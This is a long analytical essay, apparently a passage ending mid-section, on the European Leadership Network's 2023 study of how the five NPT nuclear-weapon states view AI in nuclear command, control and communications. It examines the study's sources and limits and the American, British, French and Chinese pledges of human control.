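# The European Leadership Network's study of how five nuclear-weapon states view AI in nuclear command and control

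## What the study was and how it was done

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a nuclear-armed state detects an attack, informs its leaders and carries their orders to its nuclear forces. On 13 November 2023 the European Leadership Network (ELN), a London-based non-governmental organisation, published a report on the use of artificial intelligence in these systems. It compares the views of officials and experts in China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. These are the only states that the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and diplomats often call them the P5.

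Alice Saltini (2023) concluded in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* that all five states see uses for AI in warning of attacks and advising leaders, and that none accepts a fully automated decision to launch. She also proposed that they jointly keep the riskiest kinds of AI out of NC3 for now. How reliable these conclusions are depends on what people mean by AI and where Saltini got her information.

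### One warning, from sensor to launch order

NC3 includes early-warning sensors in space, on land, in aircraft, and on and under the sea. When a missile is launched, an infrared detector on a satellite registers the heat of its engine, and a ground radar may later detect the missile itself. Saltini lists three tasks for the early-warning system: detection, warning and "attack characterisation", which means judging what kind of attack is under way. This judgement matters because a single stray missile and a mass strike call for different responses. AI software could merge data from military and civilian sensors faster than people can, help distinguish one type of attack from another, or identify launch preparations in satellite pictures.

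Operators then check the data before they inform military and political leaders. AI could speed up this check, and the case for using it gets stronger as the volume of sensor data grows. Communications links join all the steps and have to withstand both physical attack and hacking. AI could pick the best route for a message, monitor the health of the equipment or help to defend the network. Routing mistakes are less serious than detection mistakes because they usually only delay a message, while mistaking a natural phenomenon for a missile could start a war.

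Once leaders have the warning, they have to decide how to respond. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the American lieutenant general John Shanahan divides this stage into decision-making and force direction. Decision-making covers the assessment, review and consultation that come before any use of nuclear weapons. Force direction covers carrying out the decision, which includes calling off an operation. NC3, in this strict American sense, is the means by which people do both.

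Those means include decision-support systems, which are computers that process signals, suggest courses of action and set out targeting options. AI could greatly expand what they do. Saltini mentions "predictive forecasting", in which software would analyse troop movements and supply lines for signs of a threat that has not yet emerged. Decision support is the closest a machine comes to making the decision itself. A president with a few minutes to choose from three options on a screen still makes the choice, but a person or a machine has already ruled out the other options.

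Finally, the order goes to the crews who hold the weapons, and AI might speed its delivery. In the most extreme use of AI, a machine would retaliate without a human order. Saltini reads the public record as showing that all five states reject this.

Real chains of command are more complicated than this sketch. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), points out that nuclear-armed states have different procedures for authorising a launch and disclose different amounts about them. That makes it hard to define what human control would require in practice. A person in the chain can also rely too heavily on an AI system's output or trust it too little. If the output concerns the nature of an incoming attack, such an error could lead to a nuclear response.

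### Written rules and learned patterns

A lot of confusion in this field starts with the word "AI". *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Saltini, 2023) starts from the British defence ministry's definition, which describes AI as a family of technologies that may let machines do tasks that normally need human or biological intelligence. That definition covers a modern chatbot and arguably the targeting software of the Cold War.

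The older kind of software is the rule-based system, in which programmers specify what the machine must do in each case. A hypothetical rule might sound the alarm if a satellite and a radar both register an object on a ballistic path within ten minutes. Such a system works well when its inputs are predictable and badly when no rule covers the case. When it goes wrong, though, an engineer can find the rule it applied.

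Deep learning software learns its rules from data instead of having programmers write them. It consists of many layers of small computing units called artificial neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂ and so on by numbers called weights, adds the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function f, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). In the most familiar form of training, a computer runs through many examples with known answers and gradually adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to the right answer. In an image network, early layers may end up responding to edges and later ones to whole shapes. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have billions of weights and learn to predict the next piece of a text. Deep learning is often called a "black box" because an engineer who wants to know why a network of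 this size raised an alarm cannot trace the result to a single line of code, since it depends on all the weights at once.

Saltini writes that the nuclear-weapon states have already put AI into their NC3, but that those systems have little to do with today's leading models. She thinks it unhelpful even to compare the two, and she is right to insist on the difference. Sylvia Mishra and Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, make a similar distinction in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. They describe AI as integral to nuclear operations for decades and keep the word "novel" for the recent models. Knowing that nuclear command has long used AI therefore helps very little in judging the risks of a language model.

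Both the United States and the Soviet Union automated parts of their nuclear command during the Cold War. Computers helped with the logistics of launch orders and with the targeting and guidance of missiles. Both countries also automated some of their early warning so that radar data would reach officials sooner, giving them longer to deliberate before striking back. The systems mostly gave information to officers, who had to judge whether the other side had launched or was preparing to.

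According to Saltini, both governments kept those officers because they found their automated systems prone to false alarms. They concluded that people had to verify the data and make the final decision. Saltini's account of this history is short and names no particular incident.

Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack and raises a false alarm once every ten years, and the chance of a real attack in any given year is one in a thousand. Over ten thousand years, the system would raise about a thousand false alarms and ten true ones, so any given alarm would be about 99 per cent likely to be false. These figures are invented, but most alarms will be false in any system where faults are more common than attacks, even if better sensors make faults rarer. A launcher connected directly to such a system would sooner or later fire because of a fault.

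A person can check an alarm against other evidence. Oleg Shakirov's review of Russian writing for the ELN project, *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, describes how radar and command posts established that a launch had happened, after which personnel analysed the missile's parameters and decided whether the launch was valid. According to Saltini, Cold War planners generally thought automated command workable only where the human decision-makers were physically unable to act.

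Deep learning makes it harder for officers to check automated alarms. An officer who doubts a rule-based alarm can find out which sensor and which rule produced it. If a large neural network produces the alarm, the officer may not be able to trace it this way and could have to accept or reject it on faith.

### The project and its material

The ELN describes itself as independent, non-partisan and pan-European, with a network of more than 300 past, present and future leaders. Saltini was its research coordinator in 2023. She had a master's degree in Russian studies and a postgraduate certificate in non-proliferation, and had interned at the nuclear test-ban treaty organisation. She has since become an adviser on AI and nuclear policy at the Institute for Security and Technology. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025), her later ELN brief on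 the same subject, began as a paper for a European Union seminar on non-proliferation.

The US State Department paid for the 2023 project through its Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance. According to the ELN's web page for the report, the opinions are Saltini's and do not necessarily reflect the position of the network or all its members.

Saltini set out to answer five questions. How would putting AI into NC3 affect nuclear decisions? How do advanced models differ from the AI already in NC3? How do the five states' differing views and needs affect what they adopt? Do they see the risks differently? Is there common ground on which AI could support human decisions without replacing them? A machine learning specialist could answer much of the second question from the open technical literature. The third is much harder because answering it requires facts about NC3 that governments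 guard closely.

Most published work on AI in NC3 deals with the United States, so the ELN commissioned reviews of the literature on the other four countries. It called these reviews "bibliographies", but they also contain quotations, the reviewers' own analysis and policy proposals.

Fei Su and Jingdong Yuan, who both worked at SIPRI, covered China. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) draws on Chinese-language writing from open platforms and databases, and on official papers and statements. They sorted the expert writing by proposition and illustrated each proposition with one or more translated quotations, some from analysts in the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The quotations present the Chinese experts' arguments at some length, but Su and Yuan chose the passages.

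Héloïse Fayet had less material to work with. She was a research fellow at Ifri, the French Institute of International Relations, and had earlier been an analyst at the French armed forces ministry. *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Fayet, 2023) draws on official strategies and speeches, studies from two think tanks (one of them Ifri) and papers that officers wrote during their higher military education. She calls this "quite a limited pool of documents", and none of the official texts in it deals directly with AI in NC3. She says this is partly because most French officials in the field treat the matter as a non-subject.

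Shakirov's biography on the European Leadership Network's site lists research posts at three Moscow think tanks, work at the Russian Diplomatic Academy, a visiting fellowship at Tufts University in autumn 2022, and doctoral study at Johns Hopkins. He relied mainly on Russian military journals for early warning and command, and on international relations journals for strategic stability and arms control. According to the European Leadership Network's summary of his review, the two groups of authors only occasionally overlap. A "Russian expert view" may therefore be the view of military engineers whom the diplomats have never read, or the reverse.

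Saltini wrote the British review herself, using the defence ministry's 2022 AI strategy and its companion policy paper, other official statements, and work by British universities and NGOs. She left out SIPRI and the American Nuclear Threat Initiative because they are not British. She also says that a select group of experts dominates the British discussion of AI and nuclear weapons, and names the ELN among the active institutions.

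Saltini covered the United States, which had no review of its own, using open documents such as the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and studies by American research institutes.

The project then held two workshops. At the first, the reviewers presented their findings, and participants discussed what the five states might have in common and possible initial policy recommendations. The second brought in experts from all five states, including analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and people from the private sector. It included two tabletop exercises, in which players talked through an invented crisis. The players had to act on the belief that an adversary had put AI into its NC3 or was using AI-enhanced tools, and the organisers watched for paths towards or away from escalation. Many players fell back on traditional systems. The method section does not include the number of participants,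 a breakdown by country or the scenario text, so an outsider cannot judge how far the players' behaviour would carry over to real officials.

That section also lists no interviews. The executive summary refers to "a series of confidential dialogues", which were conversations among experts from the nuclear-weapon states, not private talks with governments. Some of those experts were defence practitioners and may have known more than they could say, but nothing in the method amounts to a government disclosing its systems.

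### What evidence of this kind can show

Material like this is good evidence of what governments are willing to say in public and what specialists argue about. Public promises matter because other states can hold a government to them, and arguments in military journals give some idea of what military officers consider possible. The reviews can also show where officials have published nothing, as Fayet's does for France.

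The study is poor evidence of what anyone has built or plans to build. Saltini overstates its findings in the executive summary, where she writes that the project "established" how the nuclear-weapon states are using AI in NC3 and how they seek to use it. Her main text is more careful and a better guide. She notes there that official sources give few details of how advanced models might figure in nuclear modernisation, and that secrecy surrounds the types of algorithm the five states intend to adopt. She also observes that public debate about generative AI in the armed forces does not specifically mention nuclear weapons, and that this omission is not evidence either way.

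Fayet knows the French system well, but the published record is limited, so she sometimes has to make a sensible guess. For example, France certifies its warheads by mathematical modelling instead of test explosions, and she writes that this programme "probably" uses algorithms and AI-enabled tools.

Some of the experts whom Saltini found in agreement have been reading the same things, so treating their views as independent would overstate the significance of that agreement. Su and Yuan quote two PLA analysts whose list of nuclear uses for AI follows a 2019 article by James Johnson, a scholar at the University of Aberdeen. Johnson is also a leading figure in Saltini's British review. Fayet names his book *AI and the Bomb* as the sort of work that France lacks, and Saltini's main report cites him for several of its own points about risk. When Chinese and British specialists name the same dangers,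 they may have reached the same view separately, or they may have read the same article.

Saltini wrote the main report and one of the four reviews that fed into it, at an organisation which that review lists among the participants in the British debate. By 28 July 2023, more than three months before the evidence was public, she had published the main recommendation in a commentary that the report cites. Its title described a moratorium on AI in nuclear decision-making as urgently necessary. The project was presumably well under way by then, so the commentary may simply have been an early result of it.

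Some of these weaknesses are inherent in the subject. More than two years later, SIPRI (2026) surveyed AI in the nuclear forces of China, India and the United States and still had to supplement official documents with technical, media and industry reports, because the states had not made their positions clear. Researchers without a security clearance have few other options, and getting a clearance would prevent them from publishing.

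The State Department's funding raises a separate concern, because the department belongs to one of the five governments under study and Washington had a stake in how the comparison came out. According to SIPRI, the United States opened a political declaration on military AI for other states to endorse in the same month as the report. It has also urged China and Russia to commit to human control over nuclear decisions. The funding does not make the findings wrong, and Saltini reports American interest in automating more of NC3 alongside promises of restraint. She describes the American position on human control as clear, the Chinese one as somewhat ambiguous and the Russian one as less transparent still. She may well be right, since the United States publishes far more than either, but no outside reviewer examined the American record for the project as Fayet did the French one.

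## The United States, Britain and France: public promises of human control

The United States, Britain and France have all publicly promised that people will control any use of their nuclear weapons. In a 2022 joint paper, they promised human involvement in every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use them, although, as Shanahan points out, they did not mention AI. Human control is harder to maintain over informing the decision than over executing it. A government can insist that people carry out each step after a leader decides, but to control what informs the decision, it would have to know how software had shaped every warning and assessment that reached the leader. The three governments' national statements concentrate on the decision and the order, and they have published very little about what AI may do before then.

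### The United States

The United States has published more than the other four governments about what it wants from NC3. Saltini gives four reasons why it is interested in further automation: more time for leaders to decide, better early warning, faster delivery of orders, and stronger "counterforce", the ability to find, track and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. Stronger counterforce is hard to reconcile with the wish for more time. A president with more time to deliberate is less likely to act on a false alarm, but a rival who believes that American software can find its mobile launchers may want to fire the missiles before losing them. Shanahan considers this kind of tracking especially destabilising.

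In the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human in the loop. Saltini's table of what each state might want from AI lists official and expert sources separately. American officials wanted better warning and assessment of attacks, and advanced decision-support technology, but neither of these official entries mentions AI. She may well be right that the Pentagon would use AI to meet those needs, though that is her inference, and a reader could easily mistake it for an official announcement. The official entries on situational awareness, targeting and secure communications do name AI.

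The American experts in the table want much the same things as the officials. They hope for quicker and more precise warnings, software that merges sensor data and spots anomalies, more reliable delivery systems and faster transmission of orders. Saltini reports that the official rule is that people make the final decision, however far automation advances. She adds that American officials acknowledge the danger of accidental launch and escalation.

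In December 2024 Congress wrote part of this rule into the annual defence act. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an archive copy of the provision, opens with a "sense of Congress", which is a non-binding opinion. Members saw opportunities for AI to protect strategic communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient, and model how warheads work to help maintain the stockpile. They also asked for "particular care" that such tools should not make the most critical strategic assets easier to compromise. In the statement of policy that follows, Congress said that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards. It listed the functioning of the weapons, the checks that a message really comes from the command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision on nuclear use.

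Congress did not define "positive human action" in this section. The term most naturally means something a person has to do before a weapon will fire, such as turning a key or entering a code, so that a fault or a broken connection cannot launch it. Read this way, the requirement would rule out a machine that retaliates by itself, and it is worth having in law.

However, it applies only after the president has decided. The section does not require a person to check a warning or a recommendation before it reaches the president, and early warning is one of the places where Congress welcomed AI. The section is also mildly worded (AI "should not" compromise the safeguards) and contains no reporting duty or penalty. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) described the provision more strongly, as "requiring positive human action", and linked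 it to a position Joe Biden shared with China.

One advantage of a statute over a policy review is that a new president cannot make it lapse by declining to write another. Mennesson and Harjani (2025) point out in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a commentary for a research school in Singapore, that Donald Trump skipped the Nuclear Posture Review. They find it unclear how far the 2018 review from his first term still applies. They also note that the administration's AI Action Plan does not deal with AI in NC3, and wonder whether this reflects inattention or a wish to keep rivals guessing. The plan is mostly about deregulation, infrastructure and technological leadership, so the omission is weak evidence for either explanation.

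The United States has been less willing to make the promise in documents it shares with many other states. An early draft of its 2023 declaration on military AI included a request that governments keep human control over nuclear decisions, but according to Shanahan, the published version contains no reference to nuclear weapons. In November 2025 the United States opposed a UN resolution on the risks of AI in NC3, as the Arms Control Association reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

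The clearest recent American statements come from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear arsenal. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said that advanced AI gave "decision advantage" and called for "a human decision in the loop to maximize the adoption of these capabilities", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* (2025). On this view, having a person in the loop makes it acceptable to use more AI. Shanahan quotes Cotton telling a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" but keep it subordinate to human authority.

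Admiral Richard Correll, who took over in December 2025, has taken the same position. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he told an intelligence conference that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly, for tasks from sensing to command and control, would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage". He also said that AI would not replace humans for key decisions, and that decision-support and wargaming tools could quickly model missions for leaders. People can disagree about which decisions are key. The choice to launch obviously is, but so, arguably, is the judgement that a cluster of signals on a screen is an attack. A commander who thinks that coming second could be an existential matter will also find it hard to wait until software has been proven reliable.

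Accelerating the decision process can give leaders more time to decide. Suppose, using invented figures, that a missile would land thirty minutes after launch. If detection and assessment take ten minutes and sending the order takes five, the president has fifteen minutes to decide. If software cuts those steps to four minutes and two, the president has twenty-four. But staff could use up the saved minutes preparing more options, or an adversary could cancel the gain with a faster missile.

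Shanahan thinks that the public argument about launch authority misses most of the danger. He wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 or formal decision procedures. Saltini says that AI is already there, but she is probably using the word differently, because she counts the rule-based systems of the Cold War. Shanahan considers it "all but certain" that AI will enter the systems around NC3. The US Air Force alone owns more than a hundred separate NC3 systems, and far more ordinary military networks and sensors feed into them or could.

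Suppose that an analyst in a conventional crisis asks a language model to summarise reports of troop movements. The summary goes into a regional assessment, which goes into a briefing that affects which options the president sees. A mistake by the model could then help to cause a launch, even though there is no AI in NC3, the president makes the decision and the crews perform their positive human actions. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the drafting of nuclear options. The request is practical, and it becomes more urgent as these tools spread. GovCIO Media reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own generative AI platform, has nearly two million users.

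American officials and their expert critics therefore agree about who should decide, but disagree about how many of the problems that resolves. The law and the commanders' speeches are fairly clear about the launch order but barely address the briefing that precedes it. In February 2026 SIPRI was still trying to identify the points at which the United States, China and India might be applying "meaningful control", "human judgement" or "human control", phrases that may not mean the same thing.

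### Britain

The British defence ministry set out its position in two papers published in June 2022, a Defence AI Strategy and a policy paper titled *Ambitious, safe and responsible*. It presented AI as a military advantage that Britain must not leave to its adversaries, and promised to use it lawfully and ethically. The ministry wanted to be the world's most "effective, efficient, trusted and influential" defence organisation for its size. It had already tried using AI operationally to process data for commanders during the Spring Storm exercise of May 2021.

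The ministry expected AI to "compress decision times dramatically" and often to demand responses at machine speed, conditions in which a human decision-maker has the least chance to contribute. Its remedy was "Human-Machine Teaming", in which people supply judgement and responsibility while machines supply fast analysis. It adopted five ethical principles, which require among other things that a named person answer for each system and that its users understand it well enough. For safety, it chose the familiar British defence rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practical. This allows some risk to remain where removing it would be out of proportion to the benefit. Officials said they wanted to deliver some algorithms within hours, but they did not work out how much risk would be tolerable in software that reports an incoming nuclear attack.

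The ministry addressed nuclear weapons in one sentence, undertaking to ensure that, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", it would maintain human political control of the weapons at all times. The opening clause leaves room for AI in the nuclear forces without confirming that they use it. The word "political" also narrows the promise. In Britain, only the prime minister can authorise nuclear use. A prime minister who approved a strike because a neural network had wrongly reported an attack would still have kept full political control, so the pledge would not prevent such an error.

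Saltini found no official British text that specifically explores AI for nuclear weapons systems. Her table of the five states' interests lists no official British source under early warning or secure communications. It does list official interest in merging data, supporting decisions and detecting targets, but since she found no official text on nuclear uses, these entries must come from statements about the armed forces in general. They do not show that Britain plans to use AI in the submarines that carry its deterrent.

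Her unofficial sources are richer, and include the academic work and the parliamentary debate, which was mostly about autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. In September 2022 an all-party group of parliamentarians criticised British policy on these weapons as too ambiguous. A House of Lords committee set up in January 2023 heard experts on AI in nuclear command that June. Saltini's rule was to leave out foreign organisations, but she took her list of the capabilities that the ministry considers essential from a SIPRI volume.

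British specialists disagree about whether AI would give leaders more time to respond in a crisis. Mark Fitzpatrick argued in the journal *Survival* in 2019 that expert systems and machine learning could do so by processing information faster, and so support de-escalation. James Johnson thought in the same year that AI in early warning could shorten the response time and speed up the steps towards a launch if both sides had faster processing and each feared acting second. The same software could have either effect, depending more on the adversary's behaviour than on the quality of the model.

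According to the review, human errors usually happen one at a time and seldom repeat exactly, whereas AI systems might all fail at once and keep failing in the same way. If three officers each have a one in a hundred chance of misreading a signal, and their mistakes are independent, all three will misread it once in a million cases. Three copies of a model with the same error rate will give the same wrong answer once in a hundred cases. Officers are never fully independent, because they share training and see the same screen, but a second officer is still a better check than a second copy of the same program.

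Another quoted writer pointed out that nuclear command could be automated further with traditional rule-based software, so a government that wanted more automation would not need to accept the opacity of machine learning. Officials could usefully have addressed this point. The same writer reported a near-consensus among nuclear specialists that machine learning should stay out of nuclear command even if it became technically feasible. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, experts said that avoiding extinction was perhaps the simplest argument for human control. They added that control over the final act is not enough, because leaders also need accurate information and as much time as possible to decide.

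Officials acknowledged in general terms that AI can be unpredictable and that people may trust it too much, but their papers focused mostly on the benefits. Experts examined the nuclear consequences, and the ministry did not reply in public. Saltini criticises the strategy fairly gently, writing that it remains unclear on how AI in nuclear decision-making might lead to inadvertent escalation.

Her recommendations to the British government are mostly about building competence. She wants more funding for interpretability research, which studies how neural networks reach their outputs, and more cooperation with companies and universities, because the public sector is short of AI skills. Operators and decision-makers should be trained to question a machine's output. Britain should also join the other four nuclear-weapon states in agreeing on limits and pledging to keep people involved in critical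 decisions.

The case for interpretability research is good, but Saltini describes its prospects differently in two places. In the British review she writes that the work is "showing significant promise", while in her main report, published the same month, she writes that it "has not yielded considerable results". The statements do not strictly conflict, since a field can be promising without having delivered much. The difference matters for policy because, if results are far off, a government cannot count on interpretability to make an opaque model safe for nuclear use within the life of the systems it is now buying.

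She also asks Britain to reconsider its opposition to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Britain has preferred codes of conduct, arguing that states would struggle to agree on definitions and that a treaty might become obsolete or hold back legitimate uses. Saltini replies that voluntary codes will not stop a determined adversary from handing too much control to machines. She is right, but a treaty might not stop one either unless other states could inspect the software, and she does not explain how they would.

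Ministers have returned to the subject several times since 2023, usually because a member of parliament asked about it. On 11 February 2025, the day the ELN published a later brief by Saltini, Lord West asked in the House of Lords who was working on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, and whether the government had commissioned research into high-risk uses. He told The Canary that the brief had prompted his question. According to Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Lord Coaker, a defence minister, replied on 20 February that the government does not discuss detailed nuclear command matters and that human political control would continue regardless of any use of AI. He also said that research on the risks of AI "in sensitive applications" was under way, but did not say who was doing it.

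Three months later the MP James Cartlidge asked more specifically whether AI had supported routine nuclear operations or informed policy decisions about Britain's nuclear capability. The UK Defence Journal's *MOD clarifies AI use in nuclear operations* reports that Luke Pollard, another defence minister, answered neither yes nor no. He repeated the pledge and declined to go further, saying that details would prejudice the capability. His reply of 14 May appears in another Parallel Parliament entry titled *Nuclear Weapons* (2025). On 2 March 2026 Pollard gave nearly the same answer to a question about safeguards for AI in the submarine force, as Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Weapons* (2026) records.

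The ministry in 2022 and Lord Coaker in 2025 spoke of "any use" of AI in strategic systems, while Pollard speaks of "any potential application". Pollard's wording sounds slightly more hypothetical, but that is not enough to infer a change of policy.

The British government has ended its silence only in a narrow sense. Ministers now answer questions about AI and nuclear weapons, and they have confirmed that the risks are being studied, which in 2022 was only a promise. Otherwise they repeat the 2022 formula. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because describing the software in a nuclear command system would help anyone who wanted to attack it. Naming any tasks from which the government had decided to exclude AI seems less likely to help an attacker.

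### France

French official writing on military AI is ambitious. The government calls AI an "indispensable strategic technology" and has named seven priority areas for it, including decision-making in planning and operations. According to Fayet, the joint staff wrote a paper in 2022 that anticipated the "targeted automation of decision-making processes" by 2040. Software would propose options in order of priority, and a human commander would choose at set points in the process. France has said that it will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. In case AI fails, French planners want the forces to keep a minimum ability to fight without it.

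Fayet gives several reasons for the lack of any official French document on AI in NC3. France has few specialists in nuclear strategy, and many of them consider AI too immature for serious treatment in research or doctrine. The French debate about deterrence is also conservative, so bringing AI into it would seem to spoil the "purity" of the subject.

There is also an institutional reason. In France, the president and his personal chief of staff control nuclear strategy, and the military bodies that write papers on future command have no authority to discuss it. This may be the most lasting explanation, because better software will not change the president's control over nuclear matters. By contrast, the argument that the technology is immature weakens with each new generation of models, and a country can train more specialists in a few years.

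Fayet says the French attitude rests on one of two beliefs. Either AI in nuclear command is so dangerous that even talking about it could cause a catastrophe, or nuclear command is so sensitive that nobody would ever let AI into it. People who hold either belief conclude that there is nothing to discuss, an approach Fayet criticises as "prudish". French disarmament campaigners had earlier complained that an Ifri study of military AI left out nuclear deterrence.

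The design of France's nuclear forces gives French officials a reason to be calm about AI. France has no early-warning system of its own, and it plans to retaliate after an attack, with the option of a single nuclear warning shot. Because it does not intend to fire on warning, it has less use for software that saves minutes. Fayet writes that the implications of AI are therefore "officially not a concern" for the credibility of the French deterrent.

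The nearest thing to an official statement in Fayet's review came from Emmanuel Chiva, the head of armaments at the defence ministry, at a parliamentary hearing on deterrence. Asked about AI by a member, he said that other countries already used such techniques to process information for early warning. He added that this did not call the foundations of French deterrence into question, and that France should keep watching innovation with 2050 or 2060 in mind. Fayet prints the French alongside an English version in which "both partners and adversaries" use these methods. The French word is "compétiteurs", meaning competitors, so the English wrongly implies that Chiva was also talking about France's allies.

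Saltini's table lists official French sources as highlighting the value of AI for early warning. If that entry is based on Chiva's answer, and nothing else in the French review fits as well, Saltini has presented a remark about what other states do as a French interest. The slip is small, but it affects the study's finding that all five states see value in AI for early warning, because that finding then has almost no support from official French sources.

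French specialists go slightly further than the officials. In a paper from his higher military education, General Pierre Réal wrote that any help from AI in analysing an attack would be welcome, because commanders may have only a few minutes to assess a missile launch and give political leaders options. He ruled out a system carrying out an entire nuclear mission without human supervision, whatever other powers might do. He also warned that a nuclear power which refused AI even in its conventional forces could weaken its deterrent. A French bomber on a nuclear mission has to survive the same air defences as one carrying ordinary bombs, so better conventional equipment makes the nuclear threat more believable.

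Benjamin Hautecouverture, a researcher at the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique in Paris, was less worried about machines taking over the decision than about commanders trusting an algorithm because it has been right so often. Good performance in peacetime produces this kind of trust, but an officer who has seen a system get a thousand routine cases right has learned very little about how it will behave in a nuclear crisis, where it has never been used.

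The French worry mainly about what other states will do. Fayet describes a scenario in which a nuclear power loses faith in its ability to strike back after an attack. It therefore invests in AI that detects attacks sooner, and it prepares to launch as soon as the software confirms one. If the software is wrong, the error could cause a nuclear war that no government intended, and France's own restraint would not prevent it. AI could itself cause that loss of faith. Corentin Brustlein, formerly of Ifri, feared that AI would make it easier to find mobile missiles and submarines, which nuclear states rely on to survive a first strike. This matters to France because it keeps part of its deterrent at sea.

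Réal also described a less familiar danger, which he called self-deterrence. An adversary might boast about the role of AI in its nuclear forces. French leaders, unsure how much it had really delegated to machines, might then hold back from actions they would otherwise have taken, for fear of setting off an unstable system. If he is right, a state could gain by exaggerating its reliance on AI or by staying vague about it. That would make it harder for proposals that depend on openness to work, since a government has little reason to clear up a doubt that works in its favour.

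French writers' other concerns are also about foreign countries. Hautecouverture observed that nuclear states have so far been very cautious about adding new technology to their arsenals because they prize proven systems, and he asked whether India, Pakistan and North Korea share this safety culture. Fayet found much less discussion of whether France's own command system could come to depend on AI through the conventional networks around it, which is Shanahan's worry about the American system.

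She proposes scholarships, a university chair or a regular seminar to enlarge the French expert community, and meetings between computer scientists and nuclear strategists. She would also like France to support joint work by the five nuclear-weapon states on AI and NC3. The domestic proposals are cheap and seem overdue, but if the president's circle really decides nuclear policy, more seminars will help only if someone from that circle attends.

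In March 2024, Fayet said at a panel at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation that interest in AI and nuclear weapons seemed to be growing in France, according to the center's summary, *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024). She mentioned a conference on how AI could improve detection and models of risk. She said French think tanks agreed that the country should not put AI into its NC3 and were asking how to protect the deterrent against rivals who did. Officials still considered the technology too new for anyone to foresee its effects on nuclear decisions.

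It is unclear whether French officials remained silent through 2025 and 2026. France did not support the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications that the General Assembly adopted in December 2025, since every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against it, according to RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* (2026). The vote shows that France did not want the UN's text, but it does not indicate French policy on AI in its own nuclear command.

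## China: general official statements and a detailed expert debate

China's government has published almost as little as France's about AI in its own nuclear command, but Chinese specialists have written about the subject at length. Su and Yuan quote university scholars, missile engineers and military analysts on topics from early-warning data to launchers that need less human help. Most of these specialists discuss nuclear forces in general, or American and Russian ones, so their work is better evidence of what informed people in China think AI could do than of what China is doing. Su and Yuan say in their first note that some of their aims remain "aspirational" because so little open material exists.

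### What the government has said

China made AI a national priority in July 2017, when the State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan's defence priorities were command and decision-making, military simulation and equipment. Officials meant to develop these through "military-civil fusion", a policy of sharing research and facilities between the armed forces and civilian institutions. Lora Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, found only a brief nuclear reference in the plan, concerning the security of nuclear power operations.

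China's armed forces describe their modernisation as a progression from mechanisation to "informatisation", meaning networks and sensors, and then to "intelligentisation", meaning AI. The government referred to "intelligentised warfare" in its 2019 defence white paper. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the military's science and technology commission, predicted that AI would bring a profound military revolution. He urged China to seize the chance to "change paradigms", in Su and Yuan's translation. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, translates the phrase more literally as "overtaking on a curve", which better explains the motive. Chinese strategists hope to pass the United States during a change of technology, as a driver who cannot pass a faster car on the straight may pass it on a bend.

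None of this was specifically about nuclear weapons. The government's 2015 defence white paper did call for better early warning, command and control, missile penetration and rapid response in China's nuclear forces, but it did not list AI among these priorities. Su and Yuan think, plausibly, that the experts' interest in AI fits them.

China's fullest official statement on human control is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). The ministry wrote that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. It asked countries to hold humans ultimately responsible, keep people involved throughout a weapon's life cycle, and avoid the premature use of technologies that could have serious consequences. It did not mention nuclear weapons or nuclear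 command, or define "relevant".

A generous reader could apply the sentence to a nuclear launch, because a missile launcher is clearly a weapon system. It is harder to apply to an early-warning network or a program that drafts options for leaders. Even then, the Chinese wording covers less than the American, British and French promise of human involvement in "informing and executing" a nuclear decision.

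The forum partly explains the omission. China submitted the paper to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members discuss autonomous weapons but not nuclear ones. It submitted its 2022 position paper on the ethics of AI to the same body, as China Justice Observer reported in *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications* (2022). According to Su and Yuan, officials again insisted on human control in that paper and made general suggestions for self-regulation, such as ethical guidelines. But the forum does not explain the same omission in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security by the Application* (2025), the ministry's April 2025 response to a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI. That paper again refers to "relevant weapon systems" without mentioning nuclear weapons.

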